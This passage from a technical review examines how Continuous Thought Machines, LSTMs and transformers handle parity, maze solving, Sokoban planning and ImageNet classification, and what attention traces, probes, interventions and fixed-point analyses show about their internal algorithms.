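The merged format also changes what the network has to compute. Merged entries alternate between 0 and 1, so the durations carry nearly all the information, and a run of ones reverses the parity only if its length is odd. Because the whole string lasts one unit of time, the network has to distinguish a duration of 3/32 from one of 4/32 but treat 3/32 and 5/32 alike. Networks could fail at this even with perfect gradients. Training them on single runs of ones, where the signal has almost no distance to travel,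 would distinguish this difficulty from a problem with the gradients.

### Sixty-four values at once

Darlow and colleagues gave the Continuous Thought Machine 64 random values at once and trained it to output the cumulative parity at all 64 positions. Each value became a learned vector with its position added, and eight attention heads could look up different positions at every tick. The networks had 1,024 neurons and were trained on about 12.8 million strings, each newly generated.

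The Continuous Thought Machine's accuracy generally rose with the number of ticks, and some runs with 75 or 100 ticks reached 100%. The best LSTM, with 10 ticks and about the same number of parameters, reached 67%. Training was unstable for LSTMs with more ticks, whether Darlow and colleagues computed the loss from only the last tick or used the Continuous Thought Machine's loss.

These percentages are averages over positions. A network that gets the first k positions right and guesses the rest scores ½ + k/128, so 67% corresponds to about 22 correct positions. A Continuous Thought Machine with 10 ticks got about half the string right, which corresponds to 75%. With only 10 ticks, it cannot have read those 32 positions one per tick, so it must have used several heads at once or found some other shortcut.

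The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of ticks, because the researchers usually lengthened the neurons' windows of recent inputs at the same time, from 1 input with one tick to 50 inputs with 100 ticks. Only the networks with 50 and 75 ticks had the same window length (25 inputs) and the same number of parameters.

The bit-stream results show that LSTMs can store a running sign, so their failure when given 64 values at once has another cause, most likely the difficulty of learning where to attend over many ticks. The comparison is not exact, because the strings are twice as long and the networks have to give 64 answers instead of one. A useful control would be an LSTM whose attention is forced to move along the string one position per tick, since if it succeeded, the obstacle would be choosing the order in which to read the values.

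Results also varied widely between training runs. Darlow and colleagues trained each configuration from three random starts. With 75 ticks, two runs reached perfect accuracy and one got stuck at a worse solution. Each of the three attended to the string differently.

### Reading forwards and backwards

In one successful run with 75 ticks, attention moved from the beginning of the string to the end. A network with 100 ticks did the same, and its certainty about each position rose as attention reached that position. In the other successful run with 75 ticks, attention moved from the end to the beginning, and most answers became correct together in the last few ticks. Darlow and colleagues conclude that the networks learned different algorithms, and they interpret the backward search as a form of planning.

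A single rule can produce both patterns. Start with an answer of 1 at every position and, for each −1 in the string, reverse the answers from that position to the end. The order does not affect the result. For (1, −1, −1, 1, −1), working backwards gives:

| Position read | Value | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
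| 2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 |

If the network applies this rule forwards, the answer at position 10 is final as soon as the network has read position 10. If it applies the rule backwards, every answer can still change until the network has read position 1, so all the answers become reliable only at the end. This is consistent with the sudden rise in accuracy and doesn't require the network to plan. The two networks may still work differently, but the direction of attention is not enough to show that they do.

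Darlow and colleagues also cite the order of learning as evidence that their networks use a sequential algorithm. Early in training, the networks were accurate only at the first positions, and they became accurate at later positions as training continued. This is weak evidence, because early positions depend on fewer values and are easier for any method. The networks with 75 ticks also learned in this order, although one of them ended up reading the input backwards.

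Some heads attended only to −1s, some only to 1s, and others to both. Heads that attend only to −1s fit the rule above, since only −1s change the answers. They may also be connected to the failure of a network that handled a typical string perfectly but made many errors on a string of all 1s, for which the correct answer is 1 at every position.

One possible reason is that a head that searches for −1s finds none, but softmax still forces it to attend to something. Another is that such strings are unlike any in training. Random strings of 64 values contain 32 −1s on average, and 12.8 million of them probably include none with ten or fewer −1s. A string of only −1s is just as rare, so testing it could separate the two explanations. The network should fail on it too if rarity is the cause, but succeed if the problem is the missing −1s. Either way, 100% accuracy on random strings does not mean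 that the network computes parity for every string.

### What would establish the algorithm

An attention trace is graded a "picture" on the four-grade scale because it records which values the network looks up at each tick, but not whether or how the network uses them. Darlow and colleagues report no interventions on their trained parity networks.

The simplest intervention would change a value during a run. Suppose attention moves forwards and has just passed position 20. If the network reads each value only once, reversing the value at position 20 should have no effect, while reversing the value at position 40 should reverse every answer from 40 onwards. An effect from position 20 would mean that the network reads values again, perhaps with heads whose weights are too spread out to show up in a plot of the most attended position.

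This experiment would test when the network reads, but not how it stores the running sign. To test storage, researchers could take two strings that differ only at position 5, run the network on both until attention reaches position 30, and copy part of the state from one run to the other. A probe could suggest which part to copy. If copying a few neurons or a single direction in the state reversed all later answers and did nothing else, those neurons or that direction would be a good candidate for where the sign is stored. Copying the whole state would prove little, because the run would then continue as the other one.

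The network must also store its answers, and synchronisation could do this. Suppose one neuron carries the running sign and another is active only while attention is at position 10. Their product is zero at all other ticks, so without decay their synchronisation keeps the sign it had at position 10 until the end of the run. If the trained network works like this, silencing the second neuron should damage the answer at position 10 and leave the others largely intact. This mechanism would not be enough for a network that reads backwards, because when attention reaches position 10, the running sign does not yet include the values at the start of the string.

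### The October 2026 comparison

Regan and colleagues returned to the streamed version in October 2026. Their networks received random bits one at a time, then a signal to answer whether the total was odd or even. The researchers trained them on strings of 1 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40. The ordinary transformer did poorly, as did a recurrent transformer that carries memory tokens from one block of input to the next. All the other recurrent models did well, including the original Continuous Thought Machine, its successor and the LSTM. The researchers tested no strings longer than those in training, so the result does not show whether the successful networks learned a rule that works for any length.

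The Gated Delta Network, one of the successful models, has a recurrence that is linear in its state, and it needed an adjustment to solve parity. A linear memory multiplies its content by some factor, or eigenvalue, at each step. If the factor has to lie between 0 and 1, as in a leaky neuron or an ordinary forget gate, the content can fade but never change sign. Allowing factors down to −1 lets the memory track parity by multiplying by −1 when a one arrives and by 1 otherwise. Regan and colleagues checked that their version could solve parity once they had allowed negative eigenvalues.

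They attribute the transformers' poor results to a limited ability to track a state. This explanation is less obvious for the recurrent transformer, which does have a state. However, its memory helps only if the string spans several blocks. If all 40 bits fit into one block, the model has to process them as an ordinary transformer would.

### Why parity is hard for a static transformer

Attention takes weighted averages, which reduce the effect of any single value. If a head attends equally to n values of 1 or −1, reversing one of them changes the average by 2/n, which is 0.2 for 10 values, 0.03 for 64 and 0.002 for 1,000. Each such change also reverses the parity, so the layers after the attention have to turn smaller differences into opposite answers as the string grows.

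In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that stacking more attention layers does not remove this dilution if the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the strings grow, the position codes stay within bounds, and there is a limit to how steeply each component responds to its input. Flipping one of n values then changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Two long strings that differ in a single value have opposite parity but get almost the same probabilities, so the network cannot be confidently right about both.

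The theorem describes what happens as strings become longer, so it does not rule out computing parity at a fixed length such as 40 or 64. It also allows a network to choose the right answer by a tiny margin, which gives good accuracy with low confidence. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed spread, can break the limit on steepness. In its simplest form, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), which restores a difference that averaging had almost erased.

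A static network with enough layers can compute parity without averaging over the whole string. The first layer multiplies neighbouring values in pairs, the next multiplies those products in pairs, and so on. Six layers are enough for 64 values and seven for 128, so a network with a fixed number of layers can compute parity by this method only up to a certain length.

Later theorems on state tracking, notably by Merrill and Sabharwal, allow steep responses but limit the precision of the numbers, which may grow only slowly with the length of the string. A transformer under these assumptions can compute no more than a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set limit and 0 otherwise. This bound does not rule out parity, because such a circuit can compute it. One gate checks whether there is at least one −1,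 another whether there are at least two, and so on up to n. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs, starting with the first, gives 1 if the number of −1s is odd and 0 if it is even. With three −1s, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

These later results matter more for harder kinds of state tracking, such as following five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Even for these tasks, the conclusion that a transformer must fail on long inputs depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits. The results therefore do not prove that transformers cannot compute parity.

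The poor result on 40 bits is probably at least partly a failure of learning. Training on strings of 1 to 40 bits gives every model some easy examples, but recurrent networks benefit more from them. They apply the same update to every bit, so an update that works reliably on three bits can also work on 40. A static transformer can learn a method for three bits that is useless for 40. Partial solutions don't improve its accuracy on long strings, so training gives it little guidance towards a better method.

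### Writing down the intermediate steps

A transformer that generates text can avoid the problem by writing the running parity after each value, using the text as the state that the static transformer lacks. For (1, −1, −1, 1, −1), it writes 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Each entry after the first is the product of the previous entry and the next value in the string, so the depth needed for one step does not grow with the string's length.

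The number of steps has to grow with the length of the string, because a fixed number of extra steps would only raise the maximum length the network can handle. One step per value is enough for any length, provided that the attention can still find the next value in a long string. Writing the steps can also make training easier if the training data include the correct intermediate entries, because the network then learns many two-value problems instead of one 64-value problem.

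A transformer asked for all the cumulative parities in a single pass still gets a training signal from the easy early positions, but it cannot use its answer at position 30 to compute the one at position 31. It has to work out each answer within its fixed number of layers. If it instead writes out each parity before computing the next, 64 values require 64 sequential passes, which is about the number of ticks a Continuous Thought Machine uses when it reads one position at a time.

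## Learning to solve mazes

A network receives a maze whole, like a string of bits presented all at once, and must find an order in which to work through it. Researchers have had networks give the solution either by marking every pixel on the route or by listing the moves from start to finish.

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the marking task. The input is an image of a maze with black walls and white corridors, with a red square at one end of the route and a green square at the other. The output is a map of the same size, with a 1 on every pixel of the best route and a 0 elsewhere. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is correct.

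### Marking the route pixel by pixel

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9 and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. Their recurrent network repeats one block of four convolutional layers, so it can run for more repetitions after training, unlike an ordinary network, which has a fixed number of layers with separate weights. With 44 layers in total, the recurrent network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, while an ordinary network solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five extra repetitions.

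One network's intermediate outputs show it narrowing down the answer. After four repetitions it had marked two routes leading away from the red square. By the seventh it had dropped the wrong one, but at the ninth a few pixels changed again and the answer was no longer correct.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this kind of decline "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it. The network receives the maze image again at every repetition, so it always has access to the maze. During training, it also has to continue from partial solutions reached after a random number of repetitions, which discourages behaviour that depends on how many repetitions have run.

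After training only on 9 × 9 mazes, with at most 30 repetitions, these networks solved an average of 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. Without the half-finished solutions they solved 83%, and without the repeated input they failed. With both, they solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had one wrong pixel.

Bansal and colleagues also replaced all of a network's internal features with zeros after 50 repetitions, when it had already solved the maze, and it solved the maze again. They then ran the network on one maze with features taken from a run on another, and the features moved towards the solution of the maze in the input. The changes from one repetition to the next also shrank, as they would near an attracting fixed point whose position depends on the maze. These experiments show that the answer doesn't depend on the features the network starts from, but they don't identify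 the rule that produces it.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) suggests that one such network may use dead-end filling. This procedure blocks every square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal, and repeats until no such square is left. A side corridor three squares long takes three rounds to fill, and longer ones take more. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. Whether to block a square depends only on its neighbours, so a convolutional layer can carry out each round.

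The network's output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes, which included mazes with and without loops. Any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling on a maze without loops, so the mazes with loops are the informative cases. Dead-end filling does not remove loops, and the pretrained networks, which had seen only mazes without loops, did fail on mazes with them. Dead-end filling correctly predicts this failure, although a procedure with different steps could give the same output. Adding even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved performance, but the paper could not identify the procedure that the retrained networks use.

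### Why the Continuous Thought Machine lists moves

Darlow and colleagues wanted a task that a local rule of this kind could not solve. They had the network output a list of 100 entries, each left, right, up, down or wait. If the route is shorter than 100 moves, the remaining entries are "wait". If it is longer, the network has to give only the first 100 moves.

A list of moves is harder to produce than a map of the route because its entries depend on one another. A network can classify a pixel as part of the route from the pixel's neighbours, but to output the correct fortieth move it must keep track of the position reached after the first 39. If it leaves out one move, every later entry shifts.

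They also left out positional embeddings, the codes that usually tell an attention layer where in the image each feature comes from. They did this so that the network would have to build its own representation of the maze to know where to look next, and so that it could run on mazes of any size without changes.

A convolutional front end reduces each 39 × 39 maze to a 10 × 10 grid of feature vectors, and 16 attention heads read from this grid at each of 75 ticks. The network trained for a million steps on 45,000 mazes, using each maze about 1,400 times. Its loss counted only the initial run of moves it already got right and the next five moves. Under this curriculum, the loss covers more of the route as training proceeds.

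### The 2025 results

The Continuous Thought Machine was the only model that solved the mazes with high accuracy. The best LSTM had one layer and 50 ticks, and it began to fail after about 20 moves. LSTMs with more layers or 75 ticks were less stable in training. A feed-forward network had 54.8 million parameters, compared with 32.0 million for the Continuous Thought Machine. It overfitted its training mazes, even though each feature's fixed position in the input indicated where the feature came from.

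Darlow and colleagues conclude that neural dynamics and synchronisation are useful. The LSTMs had the same curriculum and more parameters, so neither the curriculum nor the number of parameters explains why they did worse. But the LSTMs also had the same training settings, and Darlow and colleagues describe the difference as one of trainability, so an LSTM with settings chosen for it might do better.

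Darlow and colleagues averaged the attention of the 16 heads and plotted it over time. It moved along the route from the start towards the goal. They then ran the network for twice as many ticks as in training, on a maze whose route was much longer than 100 moves. Attention continued along the rest of the route, past the 100 moves that the network had been trained to list. They take this as a sign that the network learned a general procedure rather than memorising answers. Sakana AI calls the solution "very interpretable and human-like".

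The continuation is good evidence against memorised routes, but the plots still count as pictures on the four-grade scale. They are also coarse, because each feature vector represents a patch of about 4 × 4 pixels. A patch can contain parts of two neighbouring corridors, so a plot cannot always show which one the network is using. The direction of travel may come partly from the curriculum, which rewarded the early moves first.

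It is also unclear whether the network works out the route by moving its attention along it, or whether its attention follows a route it has already found. This is easy to check because the network outputs a complete list of moves at every tick. If the fortieth move usually becomes correct when attention reaches the fortieth position, the network probably works out the route as it goes. If the move is already correct before attention arrives, the network found it in some other way.

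For routes of more than 100 moves, Darlow and colleagues ran the network repeatedly. After each run, they followed its list of moves to the last valid position and moved the red start square there. This worked almost perfectly on 39 × 39 mazes for routes of any length. On 99 × 99 mazes, accuracy fell as the routes grew longer, which they attribute to the greater distance between start and goal.

In this procedure, an outside program gives the network some help by tracking the position between runs and discarding invalid moves. If a list of moves leads into a wrong branch, the network can still find its way back on the next run, because the new starting point is connected to the goal.

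### The rerun of October 2026

Regan and colleagues repeated the 39 × 39 task in October 2026 with about 10 million parameters, 50 ticks and three training runs per model. Their curriculum counted the next 25 moves instead of five. They scored the answer at the tick with the highest certainty and counted a maze as solved only if all 100 entries were right.

The table shows the share of correct moves, averaged over the runs, and the share of mazes solved in each run. Guessing among the four directions would get about 25% of the moves right. The two models listed just before the Continuous Memory Machine are variants of it, one without the long-term memory and one with an LSTM in place of the parts inherited from the Continuous Thought Machine.

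| Model | Correct moves | Mazes solved in each run | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 41.4% | 0.2%, 1.1%, 0.8% | 0.7 ± 0.5% |
| LSTM | 50.6% | 1.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.7 ± 1.7% |
| Differentiable neural computer | 82.7% | 12.8%, 12.0%, 16.7% | 13.8 ± 2.5% |
| Continuous Thought Machine | 88.8% | 18.2%, 82.0%, 12.0% | 37.4 ± 38.7% |
| Variant with an LSTM | 46.3% | 1.6%, 3.5%, 1.2% | 2.1 ± 1.2% |
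| Variant without long-term memory | 87.0% | 86.6%, 42.9%, 1.7% | 43.8 ± 42.5% |
| Continuous Memory Machine | 96.3% | 71.3%, 22.8%, 90.7% | 61.6 ± 35.0% |

One run of the Continuous Thought Machine learned the task fairly well, and the other two did about as well as the differentiable neural computer, a design from 2016, so the mean of 37.4% is not typical of any run. The smaller network can therefore represent a good solution, but training often fails to find it. The 2025 results appear to describe a single trained network, so they do not show how often training succeeds. The rerun changed the network's size, the number of ticks and the curriculum together, so the cause of its lower scores is unclear.

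The spread also makes it impossible to say whether the Continuous Memory Machine is better at mazes. Its mean is 24 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 30 points, and the older model's best run beat two of the newer model's three runs. More runs would settle this, but each run of the Continuous Memory Machine took over five days on one graphics processor.

Long-term memory also cannot explain a gain on this task. Regan and colleagues found that the short-term memory in the trained maze network attended only to the empty token, so it read nothing from either store. They suggest that the gain comes from the feed-forward layers in the added transformer.

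The advantage over the LSTM is better supported. All three runs of the Continuous Thought Machine solved more mazes than any run of the LSTM, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two models were equally good. The variant with an LSTM also scored between 1.2% and 3.5%, so the inherited parts help here, as they do on the memory tasks. Again, the result does not show which of them matters.

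The share of correct moves does not reflect much of this variation. In the Continuous Thought Machine's best run, 97.9% of moves were correct. If the errors had been independent, only about 12% of mazes would have been error-free, but the network solved 82%, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of mazes.

### What the transformer's score means

The transformer got 41.4% of moves right, so it had learned something, but it solved almost no mazes. Regan and colleagues describe their transformer baseline as causal, meaning each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For copying, recall and sorting, they specify four layers, each with its own weights, and fixed codes for position in the sequence. They don't give these details for the maze version, and it's unclear how that version received the image or what its sequence consisted of.

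The image features had no positional embeddings. Without them, attention treats the 100 features as an unordered set, so rearranging the features does not change the result. Transformers for images normally receive positional embeddings for this reason. The Continuous Thought Machine also lacked them, so the comparison may be a fair test of what each model can do without them, but it gives little evidence of how well a transformer designed for mazes would do. Researchers have trained transformers that do solve mazes, and the comparison with transformers below covers their internals.

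A more informative baseline would use the same front end with position codes, attend in both directions and output all 100 moves after a fixed number of layers. This would test whether a single pass is enough. A second version could output one move at a time and feed each move back in as input, which would give it something like the Continuous Thought Machine's extra steps.

### Does the network have a map?

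Darlow and colleagues argue that solving the task without position codes requires an internal model of the maze, including a "cognitive map" of its spatial layout. They conclude that the Continuous Thought Machine is better than the baselines at building and using such a model. Their argument depends on the front end providing no position information, which is doubtful.

Convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around the image, which gives the network information about how far each position is from the edge. For example, if a filter adds each value to its two neighbours, a row of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 after the first layer and 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 after the second. The outputs depend on position even though the inputs were all the same. With unequal filter weights, the outputs can also differ between left and right.

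The maze network's front end is the first two groups of layers from a standard 34-layer residual network, which contain 14 convolutions of this size. With these convolutions and the downsampling, each feature vector can depend on pixels up to about 44 away, which is far enough to reach every edge of a 39 × 39 maze from any position. Each feature vector may therefore encode its own coordinates and much of the surrounding layout before the first tick.

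Leaked positions could also help explain the decline on 99 × 99 mazes. In these mazes, a given distance from the left edge corresponds to a different distance from the right edge than it did in training, and nothing in training required the network to handle such combinations. A probe trained to predict each feature vector's coordinates from the vector itself would measure how much positional information the front end reveals. Placing a 39 × 39 maze inside a larger black image would test whether the Continuous Thought Machine depends on the image's edges, because the edges would move while the maze stayed the same.

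Even without any leak, a network could follow the route without a map of the maze. At each tick it could find the patch that continues the current corridor and add the new moves to its list. It would need to track its position and the direction it came from, but not represent how distant parts of the maze are connected. This account doesn't easily explain how the network would choose between branches at a junction, since the correct one may depend on a dead end many squares away. The front end, which takes input from a wide area, could provide some of the information for that choice.

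An intervention could distinguish between these possibilities, but Darlow and colleagues report none in their maze appendix, which covers the dataset, model sizes, curriculum, baselines and loss curves. Regan and colleagues retrained variants of their model and plotted attention, but did not change a trained maze network during a run and measure the effect.

The simplest experiment would be to freeze the attention query, as Hannagan did on ImageNet. If the Continuous Thought Machine reads the route as it goes, freezing the query halfway should leave the early moves correct and make the later ones worse. If all the moves stay correct, the later part of the trace is unnecessary. Another experiment would block a corridor in the image features, either before attention reaches it or after attention has passed it. Only the earlier block should affect a network that reads each part of the maze once.

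### Testing for plans in Sokoban

Researchers ran a more complete causal test on recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The architecture, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has layers that combine convolution with an LSTM's memory. In the version studied, three layers run for three internal ticks before every move. Training rewards good play but does not give the network a model of the game, so any planning has to be learned.

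Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a three-step test. They first trained probes to read two things for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The network's state has a column of 32 numbers for each square, and a probe with only 160 weights read the answers from that column alone. To check that the answers came from the network's state and not from the probes' own computation, they trained other probes on the raw board, and these did much worse.

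In the second step, they displayed the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched the arrows change. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one.

The third step was to change the state and see whether the agent followed the altered plan. Bush and colleagues report that it did. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, point out that this test used simple hand-made levels, and developed a more precise intervention for difficult ones.

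Their edit makes the smallest change to the state h that raises a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

where p holds the probe's weights. If h = (1, 5), p = (2, 0) and α = 10, the score starts at 2. The edit adds (4, 0), which raises the score to 10 and leaves the second number alone. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

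| What the probe reads | Accuracy of the probe (F1, perfect = 100) | Edits with the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will take from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The agent's path was fairly easy to read from the network's state, but changing it there rarely changed what the agent did. Changing the boxes' paths had a much larger effect. A researcher with only the probes would have had good reason to believe that the network used both. Like the agent's path, the attention trace in the maze network could be accurate but matter little to the answer.

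Half of the edits to the boxes' directions still failed. Many of these edits were for pushes that would have trapped a box, which the network tended not to make. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any direction that avoided an obvious trap worked. If they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suggest that an edit to one square may conflict with the information about other squares in the network's state.

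The two groups agree that the network has a plan and uses it, but they disagree about how it chooses one. Bush and colleagues say that it evaluates plans and that its method resembles a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, and they saw no sign that the network holds several complete plans and compares them. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

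A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), clarifies the disagreement by examining the weights. It found that some channels of the state each represent one direction of pushing. High activity at a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The convolutions between these channels shift activity by one square in the matching direction, which extends a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a path fails, negative values travel back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can take over. The network can therefore revise a plan without listing complete alternatives and comparing their values.

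The same test would be harder on the Continuous Thought Machine because none of its 2,048 neurons corresponds to a fixed place in the maze. Researchers would first need a probe that predicts the coming moves from the network's activity before attention reaches that part of the route, and that outperforms a probe on the front end's features. They could then choose a junction and edit the activity so that the probe predicts "left" instead of "right". In a maze without loops, only one branch reaches the goal, so the network might correct itself as the Sokoban agent did, and researchers would have to repeat the edit at every tick. If the network has a map, attention should turn into the left branch and the later moves should fit the corridors there. If only one move in the list changes, the edit has changed the answer but not a plan.

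## What the Continuous Thought Machine's internal activity is doing

The most detailed tests of a trained Continuous Thought Machine use photographs rather than mazes. Darlow and colleagues report that their network picks the right one of 1,000 ImageNet classes for 72.47% of validation photographs, and includes it in its top five for 89.89%. A 152-layer convolutional network processes each photograph before the first tick. The researchers were interested in the 50 ticks that follow, and they do not present these scores as competitive.

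During those ticks, the 16 attention heads shift smoothly from region to region, sometimes settling on a feature such as a nose and sometimes spreading out. Sakana AI's page for the released model, *ctm-imagenet*, describes this as learning to "look around" images without explicit training signals. The network also becomes more certain. Every photograph reaches a certainty of 0.5 within 20 ticks, and about 80% reach 0.8, most of them in fewer than ten ticks. From about tick 15, the network's most certain answer so far is more accurate than its current one. In one published example, the network predicts the right class before ending on a wrong one.

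Darlow and colleagues also found the network well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right. On CIFAR-10, it was better calibrated than an LSTM, a feed-forward network and people. But they tested the probability averaged over the ticks. If the chosen class has probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.99 at three ticks, the average is 0.73. Averaging moderates the extreme values of the late ticks, so the probability at the last tick alone may be less reliable.

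Finally, *Continuous Thought Machines* reports travelling waves. The paper arranges the neurons on a flat map using UMAP, which places neurons with similar activity close together, and patches of high activity drift across this map. It compares the patches to slow waves in the brain's cortex but assigns them no function. The neurons have no positions in the network itself, and the map makes drifting patches likely because it places neurons that become active at similar times near each other.

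Hannagan, of the carmaker Stellantis, investigated this in an October 2026 preprint. He ran the released network, without further training, on one validation photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, and its accuracy was 72.3%.

### One tick with the memory frozen

The usual search for fixed points does not apply directly to this network, because its windows of recent inputs and its synchronisation totals change at every tick. Hannagan stopped the run at a chosen tick and held the windows, the totals and the image features constant. This leaves a rule that turns one set of 4,096 activities into the next, which a researcher can apply repeatedly. His reconstruction of the rule matched the network's real next state to within a millionth.

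Hannagan applied the rule repeatedly at 12 ticks for each of 256 images. In 3,055 of the 3,072 cases, the activity settled at a fixed point. The largest eigenvalue at these points had a median size of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so they all attract nearby states. This proves only that no other fixed point lies very close by. To look further away, he restarted the rule 3,456 times, from random activities and from activities taken from other images. Every run ended at the fixed point he had found for that image and tick.

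When the network runs normally, its memory changes and the fixed point moves. Suppose a target moves by 1 unit per tick, and each tick removes 90% of the distance between the state and the target. That distance soon settles at 1.11 units before each tick and 0.11 after it. The target then moves again, so the state stays close to where the target was one tick ago. The ImageNet network shows the same pattern. On average, its state was only 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point, compared with 41.4 from the current one and 40.7 from the one two ticks earlier.

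Hannagan calls this lag largely structural. A typical tick removes about 89% of the distance to the fixed point, so the fixed point is nearly the same as the network's next state. Any network that contracts this strongly would follow a moving fixed point one tick behind. The fixed point moves a median of 37 units per tick, a distance that the contraction does not determine.

Given this contraction, the network probably keeps any longer-lasting information in the windows and the synchronisation totals, which Hannagan's frozen rule holds constant. An eigenvalue of 0.15 corresponds to a time constant of about half a tick, so activity passed directly from one state to the next usually disappears almost at once.

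### A stable rule that can still amplify

As in Qian and Pehlevan's chains, a small displacement can grow before it dies away. Consider the matrix

J = [[0.1, 3], [0, 0.1]]

Both eigenvalues of J are 0.1, yet J turns (0, 1) into (3, 0.1), which is about three times as long. The next two steps give (0.6, 0.01) and (0.09, 0.001), so the displacement grows before it shrinks. A displacement of (1, 0) shrinks to a tenth of its length in the first step. The two behave differently because the second number affects the first, but not the other way round.

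A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. For a normal matrix, eigenvalues smaller than 1 rule out growth. J is non-normal, and so is the Jacobian of the ImageNet network. At a typical fixed point, one tick stretches a nudge along the most sensitive direction by a factor of 3.2, and in the most extreme case by 74. Hannagan confirmed this by nudging the state along that direction and measuring the effect. A nudge in a random direction typically shrinks to 7% of its length, so testing only random nudges would miss the amplification.

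To measure how far the network resembles a chain, he rotated the coordinates so that the Jacobian became triangular, like J. The diagonal then holds the eigenvalues, and the entries above it hold one-way influences. The table compares the share of each matrix's size that lies above the diagonal, which is 0.999 for J.

| Matrix | One-way share |
|---|---|
| Random matrix | 0.71 |
| Trained Jacobian with its entries shuffled | 0.81 |
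| Trained front end, untrained recurrence | 0.93 |
| Trained network | 0.99 |

The architecture already favours one-way influence, and training adds to it. The amplification comes from training, since the untrained network did not stretch any direction. Hannagan identifies the pattern with balanced amplification, a mechanism that Murphy and Miller proposed in 2009 for circuits in the brain, but he leaves open what it does in the network. An experiment could test this by removing the most-stretched direction from the state at every tick and comparing the accuracy with that of a control in which a random direction is removed.

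### Every image follows much the same path

The fixed point moves from tick to tick, tracing a different curve for each image. The average curve over all images accounts for 77% of the fixed point's squared motion per tick, so most of the movement is the same regardless of the image.

To measure how much the fixed points depend on image class, Hannagan took 50 images from each of 50 classes and split each fixed point into three parts: the average position at that tick, an offset shared by images of the same class, and a remainder specific to the image. The average position accounted for 66% of the variance, the class offset for 10.5%, and the remainder for 24%. Shuffling the class labels reduced the class share to 0.7%, so the offsets reflect real differences between classes.

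Only 0.5% of the variance in the offsets lies in the plane where the average curve mainly moves. A plot of the trajectory in that plane would correctly show a similar path for every photograph, but it would leave out almost all of the activity that distinguishes the classes and determines the answer.

The direction of an offset also changes during the run. Its cosine similarity to the final offset (1 if the two point the same way) starts near zero, rises to about 0.6 between ticks 6 and 16, falls to about 0.1 near tick 25 and then recovers. A researcher therefore could not find a direction for "dog" at one tick and use it at all the others.

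The activity contains class information from the first tick, and later ticks improve it. The accuracy of Hannagan's probe rose from 79% at tick 1 to about 86% by ticks 4 to 6, then drifted down to about 83%. A probe on the synchronisation values reached 87% by tick 10 and stayed there. The network's own readout, limited to the same 50 classes, rose from 73% at tick 1 to 92% from tick 13 onwards. The probes were trained on only about 40 images per class, so they probably underestimate how much class information the activity contains. The class could be read from the fixed point one tick earlier than from the state, as expected, because the fixed point nearly equals the next state.

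### A shared schedule of attention

If the network searches each photograph differently, the attention queries it produces for one photograph should be useless for the others. Hannagan tested this on the 1,000 images, each from a different class, by replacing each image's queries during the run with those from another image.

| Attention during the run | Accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own queries | 72.3% | |
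| Another image's query at each tick | 67.5% | 7% |
| The first query, repeated at every tick | 48.0% | 34% |
| Equal attention to all 196 positions | 14.5% | 80% |
| No attention | 0.1% | 100% |

The network depends on its queries changing from tick to tick, but hardly on which image they come from. This is strong evidence against an image-specific search. The results for frozen queries and equal attention are harder to interpret because both interventions create conditions that were absent from training, which may explain part of the drop in performance. This objection applies much less to queries borrowed from other images, since they come from ordinary runs.

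The result is compatible with attention plots that look different for every photograph. The schedule of queries is largely shared across photographs, but the network compares each query with the features at every position, and this model has no position codes. The same query might therefore match a dog's nose in one photograph and a headlamp in another.

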